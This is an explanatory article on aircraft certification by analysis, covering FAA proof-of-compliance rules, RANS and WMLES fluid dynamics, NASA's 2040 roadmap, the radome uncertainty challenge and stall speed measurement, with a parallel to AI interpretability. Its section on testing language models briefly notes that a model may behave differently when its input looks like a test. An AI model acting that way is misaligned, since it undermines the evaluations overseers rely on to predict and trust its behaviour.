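# Certification by analysis: which flight regimes still need tests, and which AI behaviours interpretability can predict

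## How aircraft makers prove compliance, and the basics of CFD and interpretability

Certification by analysis means using computation, instead of flight or wind tunnel tests, to show that an aircraft meets its safety rules. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network, and one aim is to predict what an AI system will do in untested situations. Both raise the question of when an analysis may replace a test, which aviation law answers for aircraft.

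In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2024), Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues at Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center describe certification by analysis as a supplement to flight testing. They write that, for each requirement, the analysis tools must be accurate enough to give the same level of safety as a flight test would. They report limited early adoption in the industry and say that, for many kinds of requirement, it is still hard to demonstrate rigorously that the tools are credible.

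### Type certificates and the accuracy standard

A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design, rather than of any individual aircraft built to it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates under part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which places the burden of proof on the applicant. The applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has done so, and certify in a statement that it has complied. It must also submit test reports, computations and the type design (the drawings, specifications and material data that define the aircraft). The FAA then makes its own finding, and the applicant must allow any flight or ground test the FAA needs to make it.

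Computations therefore already have a formal place in the file, and the airworthiness standards set how good they must be. For airliners and other large aircraft, those standards are in part 25, whose subpart on flight covers performance, handling and stalling. Section 25.21(a), in the eCFR's *Proof of compliance*, lets the applicant show that the aircraft meets each requirement of that subpart either by testing an airplane of the type or by using "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing".

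That clause sets two conditions. "Based on" means that the calculation has to be derived from test results. On a plain reading, a simulation built only from the equations of air flow and a set of drawings would not qualify, however accurate it later turned out to be. "Equal in accuracy" requires a comparison, so the accuracy of both the test and the calculation must be known. If a flight test measures some speed to within one knot, a calculation good to three knots falls short. So, presumably, does a calculation good to half a knot if the applicant cannot show that it is.

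The same section requires the applicant to show compliance at each appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity. Applicants do not fly all of these combinations. They must systematically investigate every probable combination only where compliance "cannot be reasonably inferred from combinations investigated". Even a certification programme made up entirely of flight tests therefore includes some inference about combinations that pilots did not fly.

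Under the FAA's non-binding *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), flight tests are generally the preferred method, but simulation may replace them when the flight would be too dangerous even after the crew has rehearsed it at a safe altitude. It may also replace them when the conditions are too hard to find or create, as with a system failure in a strong crosswind, or a flight at minimum weight in an aircraft carrying heavy test equipment. Simulation can also supplement a reasonably broad flight test programme, or show that a result repeats across a range of pilots. The guide is written more for flight simulators than for computed air flow (one criterion is whether the task needs motion or an outside view), but its rule about evidence applies more widely. The applicant should validate the simulation with flight data for the conditions of interest, though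 not necessarily at the exact conditions, since those may be too risky to fly. The FAA wants higher fidelity the closer a case is to non-compliance, so a rough calculation is enough for an aircraft that passes by a wide margin.

The FAA's *Means of Compliance Considerations*, a draft advisory circular, sorts the ways of showing compliance into design review, analysis, testing and inspection. It explains that the FAA approves the data and not the analytical technique, so the agency keeps no list of approved computer codes, and using a well-established method does not guarantee the result. The draft also warns against reusing approved data for a new design without checking them again, because service history has shown that old data do not always fit the altered aircraft. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a code certified once and then stop testing, but has to make the case again for each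 requirement and each design. The FAA's *Means of Compliance* (2024) lists the circular as inactive, so the draft is better evidence of how the agency thinks than of any policy in force.

### A wing approaching stall

Most of what makes that case easy or hard in aerodynamics comes down to one piece of physics. Picture an airliner slowing down to land. Its weight hardly changes, so the wings must go on producing the same lift from slower air, and the pilot raises the nose to get it. Raising the nose increases the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compare wings of different sizes at different speeds, engineers divide out size, speed and air density and work with the lift coefficient:

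C_L = lift / (½ρV² × S)

Here ρ is the air density, V the speed and S the wing area, and ½ρV² is the dynamic pressure. A graph of C_L against angle of attack is the wing's lift curve. Much of the curve is nearly straight, with each extra degree adding about 0.1 to C_L.

The line then bends because of the boundary layer, the thin layer of air slowed by friction with the wing's skin. Air speeds up over the front of the wing's upper surface, where the pressure is low, and then has to flow towards higher pressure at the back. The fast outer air has enough momentum to do this, but the slow air next to the surface has much less, and each added degree of angle makes the pressure rise steeper. At some angle, the air near the surface stops partway along and begins to flow backwards, and the flow above it leaves the surface. This is called flow separation. While it affects only a strip near the trailing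 edge, the lift curve merely flattens. When it spreads, lift reaches a peak, the maximum lift coefficient. Beyond that angle the wing is stalled, and increasing the angle further reduces lift. The height of the peak sets the slowest speed at which the aircraft can hold itself up, so an error in lift near the maximum directly causes an error in the stall speed.

Where separation starts depends partly on the Reynolds number, which measures the momentum of the flow against its viscosity:

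Re = ρVc / μ

The length c is usually the wing's chord, its distance from front to back, and μ is the viscosity of the air. A wing with a five-metre chord moving at 70 metres per second near sea level has a Reynolds number of about 23 million. A one-tenth scale model in the same air at the same speed has a Reynolds number of about 2.3 million. The model's boundary layer is thicker relative to its chord and may separate from the surface at a different angle of attack than the full-size wing's.

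Wind tunnel results used to describe flight often combine measurement with calculation. *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology* (Mani and Dorgan, 2023), a review by an MIT researcher and a Boeing engineer, points out that wind tunnels typically cannot supply data at the full Reynolds number of flight. The model's support and the tunnel walls also affect the airflow, and the model's shape may differ from the real aircraft's to make room for the mounting. Engineers correct the measurements for these effects, and they now often compute some or all of the corrections.

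### What RANS and WMLES compute

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves the equations of air flow numerically on a mesh of small cells. Mani and Dorgan give a range of tens to hundreds of millions of cells for a complete aircraft. Turbulent eddies range from about the size of the wing's separated wake down to a fraction of a millimetre, and computing all of them over an airliner would need vastly more cells than this. Every practical method therefore computes part of the turbulence, or none of it, and uses a model for the rest.

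The approach that takes the least computation is to solve only for the average flow, without computing any eddies. It is called RANS, for Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes, after the equations that govern viscous flow. Averaging loses information. If the air at some point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second, its average speed is 10, and the square of that average is 100. But the average of the squares is (64 + 144) / 2, or 104. The momentum that the air carries depends on the squares, so the average speed alone misses the extra 4. The averaged equations contain many missing terms of this kind, which the average flow does not determine. A turbulence model has to supply them, using formulas with constants that researchers have tuned. Mani and Dorgan regard this as a heavy demand on the model, because those formulas have to account for all the effects of the eddies on the average flow.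 Boeing mostly relies on the Spalart–Allmaras model, from 1992, and Menter's shear stress transport model, from 1994.

Large-eddy simulation steps forward in time, computing the larger eddies directly as they form, drift and break up, and models only the eddies smaller than the mesh. This is difficult in the boundary layer, where even the important eddies are tiny. Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation (WMLES) therefore uses a simplified model in the layer next to the surface and computes the larger eddies everywhere else, including the outer part of the boundary layer. Much less of the result comes from a model than in RANS, but WMLES still models the smallest eddies and the air right at the surface, which matters because separation begins there.

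Hybrids of these methods use RANS for the whole boundary layer and large-eddy simulation only for the separated flow away from the surface. Boeing has used such hybrids for years. The separation they compute is sensitive to where the switch between the two methods happens. If it happens too close to the surface, where the mesh is too coarse to resolve the small eddies, the computed air there has too little friction and may separate early because of the mesh, not the physics.

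The amount of computing a method needs strongly affects whether manufacturers use it. According to Mani and Dorgan, a RANS solution for a full aircraft at low angle of attack takes eight hours or less on hundreds to thousands of processor cores, and higher angles take longer. They consider the hybrid methods too computationally demanding for the large number of flight conditions that an aerodynamic database needs. In 2023 they found WMLES promising, but they wanted more validation on varied cases, and evidence that its results do not depend on the mesh, before industry used it routinely.

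These limitations matter little in cruise. The flow stays attached, and the turbulence is mostly confined to the thin boundary layer, which behaves much like the simple flows researchers used to tune their models. A modest error in the turbulence model therefore changes the friction slightly but not the overall flow pattern. Once the flow separates, a small error in the boundary layer moves the separation point. This changes the pressure over the whole wing, which in turn affects the boundary layer, so the overall pattern may be wrong. Separation also produces large, unsteady eddies, which an average may describe badly. Mani and Dorgan likewise judge that the standard RANS models work well for attached flow and small amounts of separation, but can be inadequate where large separation dominates, as it does at high angles of attack.

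### Verification, validation and extrapolation

Anyone who relies on such a computation needs to know whether the code solves its equations correctly and whether they are the right equations. Verification addresses the first question. Mani and Dorgan give the example of a NASA website that publishes expected solutions for standard turbulence models, including the friction of air flowing over a flat plate. Two NASA codes compute that friction with the same turbulence model on finer and finer meshes, from fewer than 900 points to about 210,000, and their answers approach the same value. If an engineer runs the model in a third code and its answers approach that value too, the model is probably free of programming errors. This check does not show whether air flowing over a real plate has that friction.

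Validation compares the predictions with physical measurements. Mani and Dorgan quote a definition that ties it to "the perspective of the intended uses of the model", so a code can be valid for cruise drag but not for stall. Engineers used to compare a computation with some wind tunnel data, take the data as the truth, and declare the code validated for the application if the two roughly agreed. They now give more attention to the uncertainty in both. For example, the organisers of a series of drag prediction workshops had one model measured in two different tunnels to see how much the facility affected the results. Establishing where a new code is valid generally takes several engineers several years, so manufacturers are reluctant to switch codes even when a new one does better on a few cases.

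A CFD prediction may still be wrong even when the code has no bugs and refining the mesh further changes nothing, because the equations being solved differ from the real physics. The resulting uncertainty is called model-form uncertainty. More computing power does not reduce it, and only comparison with measurements reveals its size. For example, a turbulence model that places flow separation too far back on the wing will continue to do so however fine the mesh is.

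For example, an engineer might measure a wing's lift coefficient at three angles of attack and find that the results lie on a straight line.

| Angle of attack | Measured C_L | Straight-line prediction | True C_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8° | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10° | none | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 12° | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20° | none | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The prediction at 10° is an interpolation, meaning that it lies between measured points, and it is correct. The prediction at 20° is an extrapolation beyond those points. It is more than a third too high because the wing stalled at around 16°, which a straight line cannot represent. The line fit all three measurements perfectly, and nothing in them indicated the stall. A good CFD code is far better than a straight line because it includes a great deal of physics, but it may not include the physics that dominates beyond the last measurement.

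Distance from the data is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself, and the FAA has allowed more extrapolation where people understand what changes and what does not. For flap settings that nobody has flown, the flight test guide accepts interpolation between measurements at four or more settings, or three if the span is small and earlier data show the shape of the curve. For a heavier version of an aerodynamically similar aircraft of the same type, manufacturers have extended stall speed data to 5 percent above the highest weight tested. In the past, a manufacturer could generally extend takeoff data to airports up to 6,000 feet above the test field, and had to add 2 percent to the takeoff distance for each further 1,000 feet. Experience then showed that the accuracy of the extrapolation depended mainly on the engine model, since the aircraft's basic aerodynamics hardly change with altitude.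 So the FAA dropped the 2 percent addition, within the limits of the operating envelope, for manufacturers who have properly measured and verified the performance of the installed engines. Because the engine data still depended on measurements, the FAA kept a limit on extending them, typically 3,000 feet above the highest altitude measured.

For the most ambitious uses of analysis, a manufacturer would need predictive capability, meaning the ability to predict, with stated uncertainty, under conditions where nobody has validated the method. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote a 2021 NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that predictions for many certification scenarios are not accurate enough to replace flight testing, and that their margin of error is unknown. If a rule requires analysis to be as accurate as testing, not knowing that margin is itself an obstacle,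 because the manufacturer can't show that the analysis is accurate enough.

### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. The model converts text into lists of numbers and processes them in layers. Each layer combines its input with weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed until someone retrains the model, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. Developers can record every activation exactly, but no programmer decided what any of them should represent. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what they represent, and to use the activations and weights to explain or predict what the model does.

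One of interpretability's simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate some property of the input or of the model's processing. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher might collect a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, run the model on all of them, and record the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the harmful group and low for the harmless one. For a new request, the probe computes the same sum and compares it with a threshold. Researchers have to test how well probes perform, especially on inputs unlike those used to build them. Other methods try to trace the steps that lead to a model's output, or alter the activations to see what changes.

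The usual alternative is a behavioural test, which runs the model on chosen inputs and judges what it writes or does. Such tests are direct and will remain most of the evidence, but they cover only a sample of possible situations. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent test conversations, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials) still allows, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Over ten million conversations a day, that is up to 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and often they don't. Users make requests that no tester thought of, and some behaviour may appear only deep into a long task, or only when the model has access to something a developer would rather not give it for a test. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. More sampling helps with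 rare failures but does little about situations that the tests never contain, which are where a developer would most like to predict behaviour from the model's internals.

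## NASA's roadmap for replacing flight tests with simulation

NASA's plan for certification by analysis grew out of an earlier plan to improve CFD. In 2014, Jeffrey Slotnick of Boeing and six co-authors wrote the *CFD Vision 2030 Study* for NASA. They found that CFD could be used only in the core of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which an aircraft may fly) because it predicted separated flow poorly. Large-eddy simulation might do better near the edges, but it was still immature. The codes also lacked good ways to control errors or quantify uncertainty.

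The study set goals for 2030, with dated milestones, in six areas: computing hardware, physical modelling, algorithms, geometry and meshing, extracting knowledge from results, and combining aerodynamics with other disciplines such as structures. *Advancing CFD Vision 2030* (Slotnick, 2021) lists managing errors and uncertainties among the main aims, alongside better physics, automation and the use of exascale computers, which perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Aerospace America reported that the subcommittee in charge of the roadmap found many of the original milestones behind schedule. The subcommittee recommended moving one computing milestone back by a year, and some of the optimisation milestones have slipped by two years.

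### The 2021 Guide and its target of 2040

The 2014 study dealt with software and computers. NASA took up certification in 2018, when it awarded Boeing a contract under the name CbA2040. The team consulted manufacturers, government laboratories, universities and regulators through an online survey and a workshop. The work led to Mauery's *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (2021), usually called the Guide. Three of Mauery's eight co-authors, Slotnick, Juan Alonso and Dimitri Mavriplis, had also worked on the 2014 study.

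According to Slotnick, the Guide's vision for 2040 is that manufacturers will be able to simulate a full-scale aircraft and its engines together, in flight or in a ground test, accurately and with a reasonable amount of computing. They would know the uncertainty of the results well enough to decide how far to rely on them for certification, and would have validated the simulations against full-scale data from the most critical aircraft and engine tests.

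That last requirement is difficult for a plan meant to reduce flight testing, because only real aircraft and engines can supply full-scale data. Robert Gregg, then Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, still listed acquiring suitable flight test data and winning regulators' acceptance as challenges in *Towards Certification by Analysis for Flight Characteristics* (2022).

The Guide also has a technology roadmap and nine recommendations, which cover logistics and programme management as well as technical work. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, note that uncertainty quantification has its own development track in the Guide. One modest use the Guide suggests is adding an antenna and its radome (a streamlined cover) to an aircraft that already has a certificate.

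At the ambitious end is flight at high lift, close to stall. Slotnick gives a schedule for it in stages, counted from 2021:

- Within one to three years, CFD should match wind tunnel measurements of a representative airliner model set up for take-off and landing.
- Within three to six years, it should do the same with control surfaces, engine thrust and ice included.
- Within six to ten years or more, it should match data from a flying vehicle at chosen points in a simple manoeuvre.
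- After fifteen years or more, engineers would feed CFD results for a full-scale aircraft in a tightening low-speed turn into a flight simulation, and compare the simulation with real flight.

The final stage would therefore come in 2036 at the earliest. NASA adopted an early part of this programme as a formal challenge, to predict maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests measure it. Schaefer and colleagues expect wider use of certification by analysis between 2040 and 2050, but only if the industry overcomes its current shortcomings in quantifying uncertainty.

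### Six tasks for a manufacturer

A manufacturer that wants to use analysis sooner needs to know what to submit to the regulator. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, addressed this in *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (R-154, 2021). The document covers aircraft performance, handling, steady loads and aeroelastic stability, which is the absence of dangerous interactions between the air flow and a bending structure. It defines flight modelling broadly, including wind tunnel analysis and flight simulators as well as CFD.

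The document sets out six tasks. Suppose that a manufacturer fits a slightly larger engine casing to a certified twin-engined airliner, and that a rule requires the aircraft to climb at a gradient of at least 2.4 percent with one engine failed. The manufacturer would like to compute the new gradient and skip the climbs. In this invented case, the tasks might look like this:

1. **Configuration and process management.** The manufacturer keeps records that tie every result to one version of the geometry, the software, the mesh and the settings.
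2. **Verification of the models.** It shows that the code solves its equations correctly.
3. **Verification that the models were applied correctly.** It checks the particular runs. A perfect code gives a useless answer if someone has set the flaps to the wrong angle.
4. **Validation.** It computes climbs that the original airliner has already flown, and compares the results with the measurements.
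5. **Justification that the analysis is adequate despite possible error.** If the computed gradient is 2.7 percent and the uncertainty is 0.2 either way, the worst plausible value is 2.5 and the aircraft passes. With an uncertainty of 0.4 the worst value is 2.3, and the calculation has not shown compliance, even though its best estimate is the same.
6. **A summary assessment.** The manufacturer argues that all this evidence applies to this rule and this aircraft.

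The first four tasks are mostly careful engineering practice. The fifth is harder, because the manufacturer has to know how large its error is at a condition it has not flown. AIAA does not endorse any method for any rule, and it leaves the applicant and the regulator to judge whether an analysis is good enough. A manufacturer could therefore complete all six tasks and still have to fly the test.

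### What manufacturers hope to save

Certification flying typically takes 12 to 18 months, and longer if something goes wrong, Alonso told Button in a 2022 interview for Aerospace America. Delays add to the cost, as do problems found late, when the design is nearly fixed. *Certification by Analysis* (Kerlin, 2022), a set of slides by an Airbus loads expert, puts avoiding late surprises first among the reasons for the approach. Airbus also needs the simulations to develop the aircraft, so reusing them for certification should add less cost than starting from scratch.

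Gregg made the most concrete forecast, telling Button that analysis could thin out the matrix of flight test conditions and eventually replace 50 percent of them. Many of the computed conditions would still lie between flown ones, so much of the saving would come from interpolation, the safest kind of prediction. But Gregg gave no date and worked for a company that would benefit. Halving the number of conditions might not halve the cost, since the remaining flights would probably include the most difficult ones.

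Gregg also expected analysis to cover situations that test pilots can't safely fly, such as the failure of several engines or unusual combinations of faults. This analysis would add to the evidence behind a certificate, so a manufacturer might reasonably want it even if it replaced no flight tests.

Alonso told Button that a RANS simulation of a whole aircraft in cruise took two to four hours on 500 processor cores, or 1,000 to 2,000 core-hours. He thought certification by analysis would become exciting once engineers could routinely run 100,000 simulations, perhaps in 10 to 15 years. At the 2022 rate, that many cruise cases would need 100 to 200 million core-hours, and cases near stall would need far more. Running them routinely would therefore depend on faster hardware. Alonso estimated that graphics processors could do the work 30 times faster than ordinary processors, and that chips designed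 for a single algorithm could be 100 times faster again.

Alonso's larger hope is that cheap simulation will let engineers explore new kinds of aircraft, such as blended wing bodies, in which the wing and fuselage form one continuous shape. Nobody yet knows how to certify some of these designs, and they also have the least flight experience to validate a simulation against.

### Unknown errors and distance from experience

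Willem Doeland, a structures and materials specialist at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told Button that the need for more testing grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable with". EASA decides case by case. Virtual tests have begun to replace some physical ones for new versions of certified aircraft, if the new version is similar to the certified one and the manufacturer has validated its simulation model with flight and ground tests.

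EASA judges that distance by looking at changes to the structure, the materials, the electrical, hydraulic and flight control systems, and the permitted altitudes, speeds and temperatures. It also considers its past experience with the applicant and the applicant's software. Doeland admitted that drawing the line is difficult and takes engineering judgement. EASA lacks the knowledge and resources to examine every software tool itself, so it wants developers to write their own quality standards. Doeland worried most about codes used only by the company that wrote them, because a small group of users has fewer chances to find bugs.

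Engineers can make this judgement more quantitative for modest changes to an existing aircraft. *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations* combines flight tests or other accurate data on the original aircraft with cheaper CFD or wind tunnel results for both the original and modified versions. It then estimates the modified aircraft's performance and the model-form uncertainty in that estimate. If CFD underestimated the original's drag by 3 percent, for example, an engineer might expect a similar error after a small modification. That expectation fails if the modification causes the airflow to separate somewhere new.

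Alonso told Button that quantifying uncertainty was "absolutely necessary" for credibility with regulators, because the margin of error is so often unknown, but that none of the research was ready for practical use. Button also reports Alonso's suggestion that the flying public should demand 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent certainty. Direct comparison could never establish that level of certainty. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, so a manufacturer would need about three million comparisons without a failure to support even the lower figure. Any such claim therefore has to rely on well-understood physics and on the margins already built into the rules.

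Experts also differ on how good a simulation should be. Alonso asks only that it be as good as the flight test. *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022), a Stanford thesis, says simulations will more likely have to be better. It also proposes a useful trial, in which researchers would rebuild the aerodynamic data for an old aircraft programme using only what its engineers knew at each stage, then see whether virtual flight tests would have led to different decisions. This would be cheap compared with a new flight programme, but the people running the trial may already know how the aircraft turned out.

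### The radome challenge problem

Uncertainty quantification means identifying the sources of error in a computation, estimating the size of each, and working out their combined effect on the result. In July 2025, engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) set a public challenge through AIAA to practise it on a realistic case. The challenge uses the NASA Common Research Model, an openly available airliner shape that many groups have tested and simulated. Participants treat the model as an aircraft in service and add a radome about three metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high to the top of the fuselage.

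Air pressure pushes and pulls on the radome, which passes the force to a metal frame beneath it. The frame passes it to the fuselage through nine pin joints. Participants compute the pressures with CFD, then the load on each joint, and finally a reserve factor:

reserve factor = strength / load

A joint passes if its reserve factor is at least 1. Bekemeyer and colleagues specify eight groups of flight conditions, in which the load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight:

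| Flight condition | Altitude | Mach number | Dynamic pressure (N/m²) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 35,000 ft | 0.85 | 12,092 | Lift coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cruise | 35,000 ft | 0.85 | 12,092 | Sideslip from 0° to 5° |
| Maximum operating Mach number | 35,000 ft | 0.89 | 13,257 | Level flight |
| Dive speed (three groups) | Sea level | 0.56 | 22,191 | Load factors of 0, 1 and 2.5 |
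| Dive speed | Sea level | 0.56 | 22,191 | Sideslip from 0° to 5° |
| Dive speed and dive Mach number | 30,000 ft | 0.96 | 19,411 | Level flight |

In sideslip, the air meets the aircraft at an angle from one side. With the organisers' specified steps, the table has 20 distinct conditions. For the same flow pattern, the force on the radome is proportional to dynamic pressure, so it would be 84 percent higher at dive speed than in cruise. At Mach 0.96, the flow itself is the greater difficulty, because shock waves form on the aircraft and can change the pressures sharply.

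Bekemeyer and colleagues require participants to establish the predictive capability of their tools before deciding whether the radome passes. Requiring tools to predict beyond validated conditions is strict, but it follows from the aim of replacing flight tests. A manufacturer that has validated its model at a given flight condition has usually already flown there, so simulating that condition would not save a test.

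Few methods have met that standard for difficult flows. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a NASA workshop held in May 2025. Participants agreed that WMLES had made significant progress near maximum lift, but the remaining gaps they listed included the lack of any true prediction for a realistic high-lift shape not already used for validation.

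### Ten sources of uncertainty in, eleven out

Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask participants to address ten. Two are the model-form errors of the aerodynamic and structural calculations, which the organisers consider central to the problem. Three more arise when engineers estimate those errors from measurements, because the measurements have their own errors, may come from another kind of flow (such as flow over a smooth bump in a wind tunnel instead of a radome on an aircraft), and cover only part of the flight envelope.

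The other five are more mundane. Nobody knows the exact air pressure inside the radome. Materials, joint stiffnesses and dimensions vary from one aircraft to the next. Transferring pressures from the CFD mesh to the structural mesh introduces an error, and so does using a surrogate model, a quick approximation, in place of the full simulation. Participants can also run only a limited number of random samples.

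An invented example shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose the computed load on a pin joint is 10 kilonewtons and the joint can carry 15. Its reserve factor is 1.5. CFD error might make the true load 10 percent higher than computed, uncertain stiffness might put 15 percent more load on this joint, and the joint might be 10 percent weaker than its nominal strength. In the worst combination, the load is 10 × 1.10 × 1.15 = 12.65 kilonewtons and the strength is 13.5. The reserve factor falls to 1.07, so the joint still passes.

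But suppose the 10 percent error for CFD came from wind tunnel data at cruise, and the error at Mach 0.96 could be 25 percent. The worst load is then 14.4 kilonewtons, the reserve factor is 0.94, and the joint fails. The joint and the computed load are the same as before, so whether it passes depends on how much the error grows between the conditions with data and the conditions without.

Adding up worst cases in this way is crude, because they rarely all occur together. Engineers can instead draw each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and count how often the reserve factor stays above 1. This gives a probability that depends on the distributions they assumed. Engineers currently avoid assuming a distribution for the pressure inside the radome by running the analysis with the lowest and highest values that CFD gives at its vents. The organisers invite participants to try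 a distribution, but it would have to come from engineering judgement.

The organisers leave out the other eleven sources for different reasons:

| Sources left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| Differences between the design and the aircraft as built; small omitted parts such as brackets; the effect of bending on the air flow | Interesting, but beyond the scope of the exercise |
| Variations in the oncoming air; differences between real and simulated structural constraints; computing only a fixed number of flight points | Manufacturers and regulators already have accepted ways of handling them |
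| Error from the mesh; incomplete convergence; choice of solver settings | Established best practice exists |
| Rounding in the solver; rounding when passing pressures to the structural model | Best practice exists, and the effect is small |

These choices are reasonable for a small, rigid radome and a RANS code, the minimum the organisers expect participants to use. They would be harder to defend near stall. According to Coleman and colleagues' workshop summary, there was still much to explore about how WMLES results depend on the mesh, and researchers had done relatively little to validate high-lift simulations of wings that bend under load.

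The 21 sources do not include rare events, such as bird strike, or "unknown unknowns", which are hazards that nobody has thought of. The organisers say that including these in a simulation may be impossible or may need too much computing, so manufacturers usually cover them with safety factors and might use physical tests in a real application. A safety factor is a fixed extra margin. Button gives the example of a wing that must withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity in service, so engineers load it to 3.75 times in the test rig, a factor of 1.5. The margin helps against an unforeseen load without anyone having to estimate its probability.

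This is a large omission for a real radome, since a bird strike usually determines how strong the structure has to be. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the structural part of their problem is academic. Approved ways to certify antenna installations by analysis already exist, and regulators have accepted CFD in some of them since the early 2000s. The organisers want a documented way of handling uncertainty that engineers could apply to requirements where no such approval exists.

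### How much confidence is enough?

Each participant will finish by stating how confident they are that the radome meets the requirements. Nobody has decided how high that confidence must be, so a team might report 99.9 percent and still not know whether the radome would pass. Bekemeyer and colleagues leave the question out of the exercise because it needs much more discussion with the certification authorities.

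The analysis has to match the level of safety of the existing process, but nobody has quantified many of the uncertainties in that process. Manufacturers rarely repeat a test just to measure how much the result varies. The evidence for the process as a whole is its decades-long record of producing safe aircraft. A regulator that asks for a number from the analysis therefore has no matching number from the tests to compare it with.

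Finding one would take more testing, at least for a while. Manufacturers would have to repeat tests to measure the scatter in the results, and nobody yet knows how much of the data from one aircraft would apply to the next design. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward for a programme meant to reduce testing.

### The state of the work in late 2026

Participants in the radome challenge are due to present their results at AIAA's SciTech conference in January 2027. When the organisers published the problem, the public wind tunnel data were for the aircraft without the radome, and no one had firmly committed to collecting new measurements. A separate AIAA group has set a narrower problem, in which participants receive a few accurate data points and must predict the uncertainty of aerodynamic coefficients at conditions they have not seen. *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process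 framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification* (2026), from Pennsylvania State University, addresses that problem.

NASA's future role is less certain. Some researchers at the 2025 workshop thought certification by analysis was still very far off, because manufacturers continue to find unexpected aerodynamic problems in flight tests. Coleman and colleagues also report concern about "looming funding cuts" over the following five to seven years. In one of the three discussion groups, about two thirds wanted NASA to keep the maximum-lift challenge or something close to it, partly because a completely new one seemed unaffordable. Others feared that funders would see another similar challenge as a sign of no progress.

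NASA still funds related university work. *NASA Selects University Teams to Help Advance Aviation Research* (Margetta, 2026) announced awards to four teams in August 2026, and *NASA Funds AI Avionics Research* (Ryan, 2026) lists certification-driven design among the subjects. An earlier project by Xie, Briceno and colleagues shows what such design can involve. They turned the text of the flight performance rules in part 25 into numerical constraints, so that designers could check an aircraft against them long before anyone built it.

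European organisations are working on the acceptance of simulation as well as on its methods. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* sets out a structured approach to using simulation as a means of compliance for aircraft that take off vertically. Airbus wants to halve testing on the successor to its A320 airliner, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Aims To Halve Testing On A320 Narrowbody Replacement* (October 2026). Flight tests would remain decisive, but their main purpose could shift from exploring how the aircraft behaves to checking what engineers had already predicted.

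DLR has tried the approach on the flaps of an A320, with certification authorities on the team. Markus Fischer, the DLR board member for aeronautics, said in June 2026 that this collaboration let the two sides agree on what the authorities would accept in place of a test. Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026) quotes Fischer as saying that the virtual approach "worked" when the team compared it with existing test results. Those results came from an aircraft with decades of service, and a new design would be a harder case. Fischer expects the EU's next research programme to include certification by analysis, and said that manufacturers will have to test more at the beginning to gain trust.

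## Stall: predicting maximum lift and stall speed

An airliner's minimum speeds for take-off, climb and landing are multiples of its stall speed, which depends on maximum lift. If a manufacturer computed maximum lift instead of measuring it, an error would affect much of the aircraft's certified performance. Maximum lift is also unusually hard to compute, because the air over a wing has already begun to separate near that point.

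### How pilots and engineers measure a stall speed

Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.103, Stall Speed* (2022), pilots measure stall speed with the engines idling and the flaps and landing gear set for the phase of flight being tested. The centre of gravity must be where it gives the highest stall speed, usually its forward limit. The pilot starts from steady flight at 13 to 30 percent above the expected stall speed and slows by no more than one knot per second.

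In its flight test guide, the FAA normally asks for four to eight of these stalls at each critical combination of weight, altitude, centre of gravity and external configuration. Most standard airspeed systems are not good enough for these tests, so the test aircraft usually carries a separate one.

Section 25.201 requires the pilot to keep raising the nose until there is a clear sign of a stall. The nose may drop in a way the pilot can't readily stop, or it may stop rising even though the pilot holds the control fully back. On some large aircraft with the flaps up, the sign is buffet so heavy that the pilot can't read the instruments. On others, it is an abrupt nose-down push from a device called a stick pusher, which acts at a chosen angle of attack.

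Engineers then calculate the lift coefficient at each moment of the manoeuvre:

C_L = nW / (qS)

Here nW is the lift (the load factor times the weight), q the dynamic pressure and S the wing area. The first peak in C_L is normally the maximum lift coefficient. Lift may be slightly less than weight at that moment, so the rule corrects for it:

V_SR ≥ V_CLmax / √n

V_SR is the reference stall speed, and V_CLmax is the speed at which the lift coefficient, C_L, peaks. If C_L peaks at 114 knots while the wing carries only 90 percent of the aircraft's weight, V_SR must be at least 114 / √0.9, or about 120 knots. That 120 knots is the 1-g stall speed, the lowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft's full weight.

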